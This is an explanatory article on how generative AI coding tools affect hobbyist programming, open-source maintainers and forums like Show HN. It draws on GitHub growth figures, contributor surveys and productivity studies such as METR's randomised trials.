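# How generative AI affects hobbyist programming, open-source communities and maker culture

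## What were hobbyist programming, open source and maker culture like before AI coding tools?

Hobbyist programming means writing software for enjoyment, learning or personal use. A fair number of hobbyists also program for a living. Makers are hobbyists who build physical things, such as electronics, 3D prints or woodwork, and often share their designs. Open-source software, which overlaps with both, has code that anyone may read, use, change and redistribute under its licence. Volunteers and company employees build it together.

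Generative AI, which produces text, code, images or designs from a plain-language request, has reduced the work that hobbyist programming, open source and making used to take. People who could not program now make working software. The same tools also produce AI slop, which is low-quality generated content that people publish or submit with little checking. Researchers have measured the effects on open-source projects and technical question sites in some detail, but there is little evidence on physical making.

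Programmers shared code before the term "open source" existed. *The Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2000) traces the practice to the 1960s and 1970s, when programmers at different university and corporate laboratories routinely gave each other source code, the human-readable text of a program. Sharing stayed informal until the early 1980s, when AT&T began to enforce its claimed rights over the Unix operating system. Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, then started the Free Software Foundation. He had been unable to improve a printer program because Xerox refused to release the code. The foundation's licence let anyone use and modify the software, provided they passed on the source code under the same terms. Linux followed in 1991, and the spread of internet access brought in far more contributors.

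Hobbyists at home had their own ways to share software and learn to code. In *From monopolies to tiny tools by solo devs* (2024), the software artist Nathalie Lawhead recalls magazines that printed whole programs for readers to type in, games that circulated on floppy disks, and hours spent downloading joke programs and desktop pets. Many people Lawhead knows learned to code by customising their pages on sites such as MySpace. Relations with the industry were strained as early as 1976, when Bill Gates wrote an open letter complaining that hobbyists used his company's software without paying. Hobbyists replied that the software was popular because of them.

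### One bug, from report to repair

Suppose a free program for sorting photographs crashes whenever a folder's name contains an accented letter. A user in Lisbon opens an issue, a public bug report or feature request, on the website that hosts the project (usually GitHub). She lists what she did, her version of the program and the error message. A maintainer tries the same steps and gets the same crash. Maintainers review contributions to a project and decide what goes in, often without pay.

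Nobody has to fix it, but in this case a second user, who also has accented folders, copies the code to his machine and spends an evening finding the function that reads folder names. He corrects it and adds a small automatic test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. He then opens a pull request (a proposed change to the project's code) with a note on the cause and a link to the issue.

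The maintainer then has to read the pull request. According to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer assesses whether the code works, fits the design of the rest, has adequate tests, and can be maintained for years. She asks the contributor to use an existing function instead of the new one he wrote. He does, and she merges the pull request, which makes it part of the official code. She could also have closed it. If the fix breaks something two years later, he may have left the project, and she will have to deal with it.

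Economists call what the two users did direct engagement, a term that covers reading a project's documentation, reporting bugs and asking questions in public.

### Where hobbyists and makers fit

A lot of hobbyist software is made without this process. Lawhead wrote the Electric Zine Maker, a deliberately silly program for laying out small home-made magazines, for personal use and for friends, but it found a wider audience. Publishing this kind of software had already become harder before AI. Lawhead complains of recurring fees for the certificates that prove a program is safe, and of security software that flags home-made programs as viruses when their developers cannot afford the fees.

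Plenty of open-source work is not a hobby. *Why Hackers Do What They Do* (Lakhani and Wolf, 2005) surveyed 684 developers and found that 87% received no direct payment for their project. But 38% worked on it during office hours with a supervisor's knowledge, so Lakhani and Wolf count about 40% as paid. About 45% were professional programmers, and 40%, including some of the professionals, were self-taught with no formal training in computing.

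Making differs from writing software because a design still has to be turned into a physical object. The file for a 3D-printed bracket can be copied as easily as code, but each bracket takes plastic, a machine and someone's time. A maker who uploads the file usually adds it to a catalogue, and no maintainer has to merge it into a shared product. A bad design therefore wastes the time of people browsing the catalogue, whereas a bad pull request wastes a reviewer's time.

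Makers were improving on each other's work long before design-sharing websites existed. In *Democratizing Innovation*, von Hippel (2005) describes how Larry Stanley, a windsurfer in Hawaii, put footstraps on his board in 1978 so that he could jump waves without losing it. Within a day or two, his friends had added various kinds of footstraps to theirs. Sichel and von Hippel estimate in *Household Innovation, R&D, and New Measures of Intangible Capital* that American households together invested $41 billion in developing products in 2017, about half of what producers spent on developing new products for consumers.

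### Why people contributed without pay

Economists found this puzzling, but Lerner and Tirole explained it as an ordinary cost-benefit calculation in which a programmer takes part if her immediate and delayed payoffs add up to a positive total. The immediate payoff includes any salary and the benefit of having a bug fixed, minus the value of her time, which matters less to her if she enjoys the work. The delayed payoff consists of job offers, access to venture capital and the regard of other programmers, which Lerner and Tirole together call the "signaling incentive". In theory, this incentive is stronger when the relevant audience can see the performance, when effort has a large effect on performance, and when performance reveals a lot about talent.

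Anyone can look up who wrote which lines of open-source code, how hard the problem was and whether the solution was clever. This fits the theory that programmers volunteer partly to impress other programmers. The theory also explains why open source is often weak on documentation and friendly interfaces, which impress few programmers and so tend to attract few volunteers. It assumes that the person named on the code wrote it.

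Lerner and Tirole drew their evidence from the Apache web server, the Perl programming language and the Sendmail email system. These three projects show that some contributors' careers benefited, but they are too few to show that most contributors were motivated by their careers. Lerner and Tirole saw "a grain of truth" in the idea that people contribute because programming is fun, but could not see why a salaried programmer would not have the same fun at work.

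In 2001 and 2002, Lakhani and Wolf asked programmers why they contributed to projects hosted on the site SourceForge. About a third of those they approached responded, representing 287 projects, and each could choose up to three reasons.

| Reason for contributing | All | Volunteers | Paid contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code is intellectually stimulating to write | 44.9% | 46.1% | 43.1% |
| Improve programming skills | 41.3% | 45.8% | 33.2% |
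| Need the software for work | 33.8% | 19.3% | 55.7% |
| Believe source code should be open | 33.1% | 34.8% | 30.6% |
| Need the software outside work | 29.7% | 37.0% | 18.9% |
| Feel obliged to give something back | 28.6% | 29.6% | 26.9% |
| Enhance professional status | 17.5% | 13.9% | 22.8% |
| Enhance reputation in the community | 11.0% | 12.0% | 9.5% |

Counting both kinds of need, 58.7% wanted the software for themselves. Reputation ranked last, which seems to weaken Lerner and Tirole's argument, though people may be reluctant to admit to vanity. Respondents who cared about their reputation in the community did put in more hours, but the effect was about a third as large as that of feeling creative, and the full model explained only 18% of the variation in hours.

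Enjoyment appears to be the stronger motive, at least among the developers Lakhani and Wolf surveyed. More than 61% of them rated their project at least as creative as anything they had ever done. But the sample consisted of listed developers on projects with more than one member, and 97.5% of them were men. It left out solitary hobbyists and one-time contributors, who submit a single pull request or issue. The survey is also old. *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021) put questions from it and two other surveys of the period to 242 contributors, and found that motives had shifted as open source matured and that individuals' motives change as they keep contributing.

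Von Hippel argues that people build or modify products to meet their own needs. They have a strong reason to get the details right because they benefit from using the product, whereas a manufacturer profits from selling it. They also know things about their needs that are hard to explain to anyone else. In one sample of people running Apache, 19% had modified it to suit themselves, and they were more satisfied than the rest. Users often give their designs away, partly because designs are hard to keep secret and partly because other people then improve them.

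He adds that some people want the process more than the product. He suggests that a crossword addict would object that a completed puzzle spoils the fun.

### The onion model

Researchers often describe the people around an open-source project as layers of an onion. In *Core and periphery in Free/Libre and Open Source software team communications*, Crowston, Wei and colleagues put core developers, who write most of the code and oversee the design, at the centre. Co-developers surround them and submit fixes for the core to review. The next layer is active users, who report bugs and test new releases, and the outermost is passive users, whose number can't be determined.

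Crowston and colleagues examined bug discussions in 116 open-source projects and found that the core group was a small fraction of the participants, whichever of three methods they used to identify it. In Gaim, an instant-messaging program, 1,521 people had joined the discussions and the project listed 11 developers. They also cite earlier work on Apache, in which about 15 developers had written more than 80% of the code for new functions, while the 15 busiest bug reporters had filed only 5% of reports.

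The onion model is also supposed to describe how contributors advance. A newcomer follows the mailing list, learns the project's norms, reports bugs and sends small patches (corrections to the code). If the core members come to trust her, they give her the right to change the code directly. A few people eventually join the core and replace maintainers who leave, so a project that stops recruiting newcomers will eventually run out of maintainers.

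The evidence is weaker for the onion model's claim that people move inward through its layers in order. *The Onion Patch* (Jergensen, Sarma and Wagstrom, 2011) examined ten years of records from GNOME, a family of desktop programs for Linux, and found little evidence of this progression. In the six projects it analysed, about 82% of members took part only through technical channels, and about 65% of those only through the source code, with no sign of an apprenticeship on the mailing list. Very experienced developers tended to move away from writing code. *Task-based structures in open source software* mapped another large project and found no evidence that bug-fixing belongs in the layer where the onion model puts it, though it did find that people nearer the core were better at solving problems. So projects do have a small centre and a large fringe, and people do move inward, but by more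 than one route.

### Why effort mattered

The man who fixed the accented folders gave up an evening, which was a decent sign of commitment because few people spend an evening on the code of a project they do not care about. The time a fix took also kept the review queue short. As an invented example, if a fix takes four hours to write and half an hour to review, a maintainer with five spare hours a week can review ten fixes. Those ten fixes take other people forty hours to write, and most small projects never attract that much work. If a fix takes only two minutes to write, one stranger can use up the maintainer's review time for the week in twenty minutes. Afroz and colleagues similarly argue that a plausible contribution used to require knowledge of the project and sustained effort, which partly held down the burden of review.

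Open-source projects never had a very good way to filter contributions. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026), a company's fairly candid account of its own industry, describes how contributors in the days of mailing lists had to subscribe, learn the culture, format a patch correctly and explain why it mattered. This "filtered for engagement" without guaranteeing quality, and it also kept people out. Projects therefore spent years making contribution easier, with pull requests and "good first issue" labels that point beginners to suitable bugs. Low-value submissions were common anyway. Mozilla and GNOME built systems for sorting bug reports, and automated scanners were sending maintainers waves of reports long before language models did.

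One mentor whose emails Afroz and colleagues analysed could once tell from the mistakes in a newcomer's patch what had confused its author, and so knew what to teach. Abigail Cabunoc Mayes, who works on open source at GitHub, says a maintainer can now spend 45 minutes on an encouraging reply to a polished pull request, then hear nothing or learn that the contributor cannot explain the change. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, says AI removed the "natural barrier to entry" that had let projects trust strangers by default.

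### Assistants, then agents

Coding assistants came first. In 2021 GitHub previewed Copilot, which uses a language model trained on public code to suggest the next few lines as a programmer types. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in late 2022, could write whole functions and answer questions that people had previously asked in public forums. The user still had to put the code in place, run it and work out why it failed. Copilot gained a free tier in December 2024, according to *OSS Is Going Just Great*, a sardonic timeline of AI's effects on open source. By 2025, Afroz and colleagues note, 84% of developers in the annual survey by the question site Stack Overflow used AI tools or planned to, and 51% used them daily.

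A coding agent writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again, over many steps and with little supervision. *OSS Is Going Just Great* dates the preview of Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, to February 2025. That month the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" for having an AI write software from plain-language requests without reading most of the code. Some economists use the term for any use of software packages through an AI. Claude Code's full release and OpenAI's Codex followed in May 2025, and by February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* documented agents that completed programming tasks of several hours on their own. That month, according to *OSS Is Going Just Great*, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown security flaws in open-source libraries during internal testing.

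## Are more people making and sharing software, and does their work still find an audience?

In September 2025, when coding agents were a few months old, the programmer Mike Judge argued that if developers had become as productive as they claimed, there should be a flood of shovelware (cheap software turned out in bulk), including 10,000 Tetris clones on the PC games store Steam. The blog post *The shovelware cometh* (2026) returned to the question in February, just after Pete Goldsmith noticed a surge on Show HN, the section of the forum Hacker News where people present things they have built.

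A surge like that can mean that people who had never programmed before have started, that existing programmers are finishing more of their ideas, or that automated accounts are posting projects nobody has looked at closely. Only the first would make the hobby larger. Published figures mostly don't distinguish these causes because they count posts and code rather than people.

### What GitHub's numbers count

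GitHub publishes the biggest counts. It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* reports 121 million new repositories (each holds a project's code and its history) in 2025 and 43.2 million merged pull requests a month. Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, put the year's commits (saved sets of changes to a repository) at 1 billion, in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog.

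The 2026 figures come from two posts in which GitHub apologized for several outages. Its chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, included charts of the site's growth to explain the strain. The first post appeared in April (GitHub, 2026), and the second is *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*.

| Per month | 2025 average | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New repositories | 10 million | 20 million | 24 million |
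| Merged pull requests | 43 million | 90 million | 130 million |
| Commits | 83 million | 1.4 billion | 2.9 billion |

The jump in commits after 2025 is so large that GitHub may not have counted them the same way in both years. April and August are safer to compare. Over those four months, commits doubled, while merged pull requests rose by 44% and new repositories by only 20%, so most of the recent growth seems to be extra activity within projects. An agent that saves its work every few minutes produces many commits for one program, so commits are a poor measure of how much software exists. In November, the Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026) reported 7.38 billion commits in a single month (*一个月73.8亿次提交！GitHub被AI代码挤爆，增配400万核还不够*). If that is right, the monthly total more than doubled again after August.

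The number of accounts is GitHub's closest measure of how many people use it. Its 2025 report listed more than 180 million developers, and *GitHub's Agent Era* (2026), a summary of an interview with Daigle, puts the figure at 200 million by June 2026, a rise of about 11%. The roughly 20 million extra accounts could include many newcomers, but they also include second accounts and abandoned ones. Activity grew much faster than the number of accounts, so the average account must be far more active than before.

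Daigle, for example, adds to the commit figures without being a new developer. AI got him coding again, and he now talks of starting 15 agents on a Saturday to sift pull requests and online posts.

The company attributes more of the growth to newcomers. According to the description of Daigle's appearance on the podcast *AI & I*, the growth comes from more humans as well as their agents, and some people in legal, sales and marketing jobs now build apps. This is plausible, but Daigle is also Microsoft's chief marketing officer for developer products and has an obvious interest in promoting that explanation.

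Much of the activity has little to do with open source. In 2025, 63% of GitHub's repositories were public, but 81.5% of contributions went to private ones, many of which belong to companies. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* comes closer to measuring open collaboration by counting the code uploads and pull requests that developers in one country send to public repositories in another. That total grew by 16% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, its second-fastest quarterly growth on record. In those months, Fedorov's team concluded that GitHub had to plan for 30 times its existing scale.

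### How much of it agents write

In September 2026, agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests, more than 40% of the total, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). In March they had drafted about 17 million, or 17%. A person usually asked for the change and may have read all of it or none, so these figures don't measure automated accounts.

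A rough calculation from the same figures suggests that the pull requests people started themselves also increased, so agents may not be replacing human work. Agents started 17 million pull requests in March, or 17% of the total, which implies about 100 million overall and some 83 million not started by an agent. In September the total was at most 275 million, of which up to 165 million were not started by an agent. There may have been no increase if the agents' share in September, reported only as "more than 40%", was much higher than 40%. Some of the pull requests people started will contain AI code that they pasted in, and company work probably makes up most of both totals.

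In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched for traces of coding agents, such as files of instructions for an agent, commits that credit one as co-author, and pull requests that one opened. Between 72% and 76% of 12,794 projects created after August 2025 had such traces, compared with 26% to 33% of 127,670 older projects.

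Older projects are also adopting agents, but more slowly. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, which explains the detection method, puts adoption at 15% to 19% for mid-October 2025. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes (2026) reports 22% to 29% from a later run.

AI use is also heavier in the new projects. Among projects with traces of it, 41% of the new ones had AI help on more than a fifth of their commits, compared with 21% of the older ones. The new projects had fewer contributors, yet many were as large after a few months as projects that had been running for years, which suggests more output per person.

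The true share of new projects that use agents could be higher, because some people use agents without leaving a trace. Robbes and colleagues saw strong signs of this. But their sample isn't typical of new software. Every project in it had at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and ten stars (bookmarks from other users). The commit threshold favours projects that agents work on, and the star threshold excludes projects that nobody noticed. Many of the new projects were tools for coding agents, so their developers were unusually likely to use one. The study is good evidence that people who start projects that get noticed now mostly use agents, but it can't show whether those people are new to programming.

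### What happened on Show HN

Readers of Hacker News, a site owned by the start-up investor Y Combinator, vote on links, and the most popular current links appear on the front page. In a Show HN post, people share something they made that others can try. Each post starts with one point, from the poster.

After a project they posted to Show HN, the Hacker News category for sharing one's own work, got little attention in early 2026, Arthur Cnops charted the category's monthly data from February 2023 onward in *Is Show HN Dead?* (2026). The number of posts had risen steeply to about 4,800 in January 2026, or 15.2% of all stories on the site. Of these, 37.2%, or nearly 1,800, stayed at one point, meaning nobody else had voted for them, compared with 26.2% of other posts. Show HN posts used to do better than the rest of the site on this measure.

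The posts also have less time to be seen. During the American daytime, a new post stayed on the first page of Show HN for an estimated 2.9 hours. The average post drew 3.1 comments.

Even that average overstates how well a typical post does, because a few big hits pull it up. jonno.nz's *Your Show HN dies in 7 hours* collected 41,301 posts from the 12 months to mid-2026 and found that the median post got two points. The third most popular was by an airline pilot who had turned years of flight logs into interactive globes. It earned 1,539 points and had 123 comments by that evening, but it got only three more comments on the third day and none in the second week.

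These analyses count posts. Someone could use the same records to count new posters and those who repeatedly shared projects, but one person may have several accounts. In one discussion about limiting new accounts, a long-standing user said they created throwaway accounts to show their projects so that nobody could connect their real name to their usual comments.

### The limit on new accounts

In February 2026 the site's lead moderator, who posts as dang, agreed that something had to be done but was not sure what. One suggestion was a queue in which experienced users would help newcomers improve their posts. The essayist Gwern replied that nobody would do such skilled work for free on projects that everyone would forget within a day.

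By early March, the moderator dang was saying that a flood of generated projects, often just generated code with a generated description, was overwhelming the system with noise. But dang did not want to ban them, saying that some were good, that there was nothing wrong with more people making things, and that there was no obvious way to identify the generated ones anyway. One user who checked the newest submissions found only two that looked AI-made, and thought scam blog posts were the bigger nuisance.

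*Hacker News moves toward restricting Show HN posts* (2026) reported on 9 March that the moderators were considering a limit, and they introduced one that month. They now show new users who try to post a Show HN a message about "a massive influx", mostly from people unfamiliar with the site, and advise them to take part for a while first. This is the most direct evidence that newcomers account for much of the rise, because the moderators can see the accounts, though people new to Hacker News may be experienced programmers.

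The limit has blocked some people it was probably not aimed at. In May the user upwindchange, in *Can anyone point me to a ShowHN first post policy documentation?*, described being blocked after almost a year of work on a program that lets an AI operate a web browser. Another user offered to post it instead. Enforcement seemed uneven, as someone else in the thread had seen new accounts get through. In February dang had pointed to a good post by a new user, about a new version of the smartwatch system AsteroidOS, as an example of what a strict rule would keep out. The limit was still in force in June, when cskilbeck, whose account was less than an hour old, complained in *We're temporarily restricting Show HNs because of an influx* of having spent 20 minutes on a post before finding out about it.

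The monthly count of Show HN posts dipped in March. *Scoring Show HN submissions for AI design patterns* reports dang's observation that the dip coincided with the introduction of the restricted page that newer accounts see. Since then, the count has depended on the moderators' rule as well as on how much people are making, so a later fall would not show that the boom was over.

App stores and package registries (public libraries of reusable code) would answer Judge's question better, because each product there has a named publisher, but evidence from them is harder to find. The blogger who noted the coming limit on Show HN had also written about longer waits for App Review, Apple's check on apps before it lists them. More submissions could explain the longer waits, but so could stricter checks or fewer reviewers.

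### Software with one user

A lot of new software never appears on a forum or in a store. Someone wants a small tool, asks an AI to make it, and uses it.

Willison's collection of tools, which he calls vibe-coded, is the best-documented example. By November 2026 he had "244 and counting". One takes the address of a post on the social network Bluesky and displays the whole thread as nested replies, with a button to hide everyone except the original author and a tab that puts the newest messages first. Willison built it over 15 commits, with help from ChatGPT and several versions of Claude. When the collection became awkward to browse, he used leftover credits for the Fable 5.2 model to sort the tools by the code libraries and web services they use.

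Willison's collection is unusual because he publishes it. He is also a very experienced programmer, so it shows that one person can now make many more things but is little evidence about beginners. None of the counts above would capture it properly, because all 244 tools sit in a single GitHub repository and most were never announced as products. People who make a tool for themselves and keep it on their own computer leave no public trace, so nobody knows whether they are the largest group of new programmers or a small one.

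Low scores on Hacker News don't matter when a program has only one user. Lawhead's Electric Zine Maker also began as a program for personal use, and gained an audience by accident. But personal software may shrink the audience for everyone else's, because people who can get a tool made to order have less reason to try a stranger's. One Hacker News user didn't mind AI in a cool app but was bored by anything "I could've vibe coded in an hour". Another thought people had raised their standards and were now unimpressed by projects they would have admired two years earlier.

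### Does generated work crowd out the rest?

Generated projects displace a human-made one if it would have found readers without them but now doesn't. Displacement would probably lower scores, but scores can also fall for other reasons.

A drop in the average score per post doesn't show whether existing projects are losing votes. As an invented example, suppose readers give 1,000 votes a day to 100 posts, an average of ten each, and then 100 generated projects start arriving daily. If readers recognise the generated projects as weak and skip them, the average drops to five, but the original 100 still collect all 1,000 votes. If readers can't tell which is which and spread their votes evenly, the average is also five, but the original 100 lose half their votes. The same would happen if the extra 100 were handmade and just as good.

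Scores on Hacker News also fell long before generative AI. *Hacker News Analysis* (2011) found that the median score declined as the site grew, and suggested that this was to be expected because only a fixed number of items can reach the front page. The number of high-scoring posts rose over the same period, at least until about 2010, so more good work can reach readers even while the typical score falls.

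The comparison with other posts on the site is more informative, because Show HN went from doing better than the rest to doing clearly worse. If Hacker News readers had simply become less generous, every kind of post would have suffered. Something changed about Show HN in particular, which could be crowding on its own page, weaker projects or both.

The 2.9 hours on the first page are the best evidence for crowding, because that figure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the projects. A post has to win votes while people can see it, and a good one gets no more time than a bad one unless somebody notices it quickly. When a user asked the moderator, dang, whether good posts were getting lost because there were too many for people to process, he answered, "Yes I believe that's it." The sceptic who had found only two AI-looking submissions replied that just a dozen or so projects reached the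 front page in a week, which seemed manageable. That is true of the front page, which has a fixed number of places however many people compete for them.

Cnops looked for neglected work by searching the posts stuck on one point for projects with a long history of commits. Some were very good, and the article names three that deserved more attention, including a habit tracker called Neohabit. Others had taken months and were not compelling at all. Good work does go unseen, but Cnops did not make the same search among posts from 2022, when good projects were surely overlooked too.

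A proper test would require knowing which projects were generated. The design-scoring project made a start by loading the web pages of about 1,000 Show HN submissions and automatically checking them for 16 habits of AI-made design, such as purple colour schemes and rows of identical cards with an icon on top. A manual check put the false positives at perhaps 5% to 10%. The write-up doesn't relate the results to votes, and a generated web page can advertise a program that somebody wrote by hand. The project's author also admits that such pages all looked alike before AI, because everyone used the same template.

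The limit on new accounts could settle part of the question. If crowding was the problem, established users' posts should have earned more votes after it took effect, but if those posts had just become less interesting, it should have made little difference. The available figures can't be used to test this, because Cnops's stop in January, two months too early, and jonno.nz's median covers a year that includes months before and after the change.

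A handmade project posted to Show HN probably gets less notice than it would have three years ago, largely because so many more projects are posted. The evidence that people are making fewer handmade projects as a result is much weaker. Hacker News users also worry about losing something besides votes. One told dang, a moderator of the site, that the value of Show HN lay mostly in the work and attention people had put into their projects, rather than in the projects themselves, and that readers were willing to give their own attention in return.

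## Do AI tools help the people who already contribute to open source?

Researchers need to know which developers used AI and when to tell whether it helped them get more done, because increased GitHub activity alone doesn't prove that it did. Most developers don't say whether they used AI.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, got round this by training a classifier to recognise AI-written code. They started with Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) that people had written in 2018, before capable models existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. The classifier learned from these pairs of human-written and AI-written functions, which did roughly the same job. Given a new pair, it rates the AI's function as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

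Researchers used a classifier to detect AI-written code in 31 million commits that 160,097 developers made to open-source Python projects between 2019 and 2024. By the end of 2024, AI wrote an estimated 29% of the Python functions that American developers contributed, compared with 23% to 24% in Germany and France and 20% in India.

Daniotti and colleagues estimated the effect on output by comparing each American developer's commits across quarters, after removing trends that affected everyone. Going from no AI use to using it for 29% of code was associated with a 3.6% rise in quarterly commits, or about two extra for someone who usually makes 50. Experienced developers' commits rose by 6.2%, while early-career developers had no statistically significant gain, although they relied on AI more. People who had just joined GitHub used it for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the longest-standing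 users.

In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Daniotti and colleagues put the American share at 30.1% and the rise in commits at 2.4%. They suggested that heavier use by beginners would narrow the gap between junior and senior programmers if other things stayed equal. In the published version, which has a smaller sample and a separate estimate for each group, they warn that the gap may widen.

The 3.6% rise is small, and AI may not have caused all of it. A developer who starts an ambitious project might turn to AI and commit more code in the same quarter, and according to the preprint, its design isn't ideal for establishing cause. On the other hand, the classifier's errors in measuring AI use probably make the estimate too low. The data also stop at the end of 2024, just before coding agents arrived, and commits don't measure code quality.

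### What Copilot did inside projects

Many maintainers would rather spend more time coding and less time running the project. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, studied what happened to this balance when some of them got GitHub Copilot free. When Copilot went on general sale in June 2022, GitHub gave free access to developers on one side of a cutoff in an internal ranking. Developers just either side of the cutoff should be nearly alike apart from the free access, so a difference between them is probably due to Copilot. The study followed 187,489 developers weekly from July 2022 to July 2024.

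Developers with free access spent more of their time on coding and less on project management for the full two years. They worked more on their own, collaborated less, and explored new things more. The change was larger among less able developers, and it held for both volunteers and people working for an employer. GitHub helped fund the research, which could not have been done without its data, and the co-authors included one GitHub employee and one Microsoft employee.

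The study's economic model shows why Copilot did not necessarily relieve maintainers of management. It treats Copilot as reducing the effort that coding takes. A maintainer has a fixed amount of effort to divide between coding and management, and when coding takes less effort, she does more of it. Whether she does less management depends on how readily she substitutes coding for management, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

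Suppose a maintainer splits ten hours evenly between coding and management, each task takes an hour, and Copilot halves the time for a coding task. If she readily substitutes one kind of work for the other (an elasticity of 2), then in the model she codes for 6 hours 40 minutes and manages for 3 hours 20 minutes. If the two kinds of work complement each other (an elasticity of 0.5), her management time rises to about 5 hours 50 minutes. Management still falls from 50% of her tasks to about 41%, because she completes so many more coding tasks. A falling share of management activity is therefore consistent with a maintainer doing either more or less management.

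Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, studied whole projects instead of individuals. GitHub gave them the proportion of each project's contributors who used Copilot in each month of 2021 and 2022. They compared 4,491 projects that used Copilot with 3,146 that didn't. For each Copilot project, they built a weighted average of non-Copilot projects that had followed the same path beforehand. They used this average to estimate what would have happened without Copilot.

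Merged pull requests rose by 5.9%, because more people got code accepted (up 3.4%) and each of them got slightly more accepted (up 2.1%). The average pull request took 8% longer to merge and received 6.5% more comments. Even so, projects merged 4.1% more pull requests within three days of submission. Bug reports rose in total but not per merged pull request, so Song and colleagues found no sign that the code had become worse.

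Core developers in the sample benefited most. Their share of merged pull requests rose by 6.5%, and merging changes from peripheral developers took relatively longer than before. Core developers also did more reviews in total, with more of them reviewing and each completing more. The sample leaves out the typical hobby project because it includes only projects with at least three contributors a month.

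Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) reached a less positive conclusion in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*. Copilot's preview, which began in June 2021, officially supported five languages, including Python and JavaScript, but not others such as Java and C#. They compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned projects in the supported languages with 1,095 in other languages, from a year before the preview to a year after. Projects in the supported languages gained 17.7% more lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests, but contributors also had to make 2.4% more revisions after submitting, even after accounting for the extra pull requests.

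Xu and colleagues then followed 1,699 contributors to these projects and sorted them by how many commits they had made before the preview:

| Change after the preview | Least active quarter | Most active quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +43.5% | −19% |
| Pull requests submitted | +17.7% | no clear change |
| Reviews of others' pull requests | no clear change | +6.5% |

They think Copilot shifts work to experts, who write less of their own code because they have to check the extra code that less experienced people produce with it. Their yearly figures make it hard to believe that this is the full explanation. Before the preview, the average core contributor at Microsoft made 976 commits and 166 reviews a year. They estimate that afterwards, that person did about ten more reviews and made 164 fewer commits a year. Those ten reviews would have to be extremely slow to take up the time for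 164 commits. Pull requests fell by only nine, from 160, so part of the drop in commits may be the same work saved in fewer steps.

Xu and colleagues couldn't see who used Copilot, so anything else that affected Python projects differently from C# projects at Microsoft would show up as an effect of AI. The increase in core contributors' reviews was only weakly significant in their main comparison. People selected for being unusually active one year tend to slow down the next, with or without Copilot. Comparing them with equally active users of unsupported languages should remove most of that effect, as long as both groups would otherwise have slowed at the same rate.

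Both project-level studies found that experienced contributors reviewed more, so that result is fairly secure, at least for 2021 and 2022. Only Xu and colleagues found that they also wrote less, while Song and colleagues found that their share of accepted work rose. Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that maintainers moved away from management is compatible with both studies. A maintainer with a free tool gets through her own coding faster, but when everyone around her has the tool too, they send her more to review.

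*Beyond Code*, a 2025 paper, studied a period when some open-source developers suddenly lost access to ChatGPT, and estimates that knowledge sharing rose by 9.6% when they got it back. AI may therefore not make open-source work more solitary. A chatbot that explains unfamiliar code may make people more willing to join a discussion, whereas a tool that completes lines mostly helps with typing.

### METR's two trials

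All of these researchers counted activity, which can rise without anyone getting more done. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead timed developers on tasks chosen in advance. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who, on average, had worked on their projects for five years and made about 1,500 commits to them. The projects were old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. One participant wrote on domenic.me about working on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

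Each developer listed real tasks, up to about two hours long, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. One task was to fix a sentence-splitting function that treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a new sentence. Its developer forecast an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it, was assigned to work without AI, and finished in 24 minutes.

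On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. They recorded their working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for, and most recorded their screens. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after the trial they still believed it had made them 20% faster. The experts METR asked for predictions were further off, with economists predicting that AI would make the developers 39% faster and machine-learning experts predicting 38%.

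In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported having to make major changes to its code. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Unfamiliarity with the editor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown, because developers who used a similar editor in both conditions were 24% slower with AI. But the study had only 16 developers, and METR warned that the result might not hold for newer tools, small new projects or unfamiliar code.

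That trial tested an older generation of tools. METR began another in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026. Across more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

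METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because the people who get the most from AI had become hard to study. More developers now refused to do half their work without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some developers from taking part.

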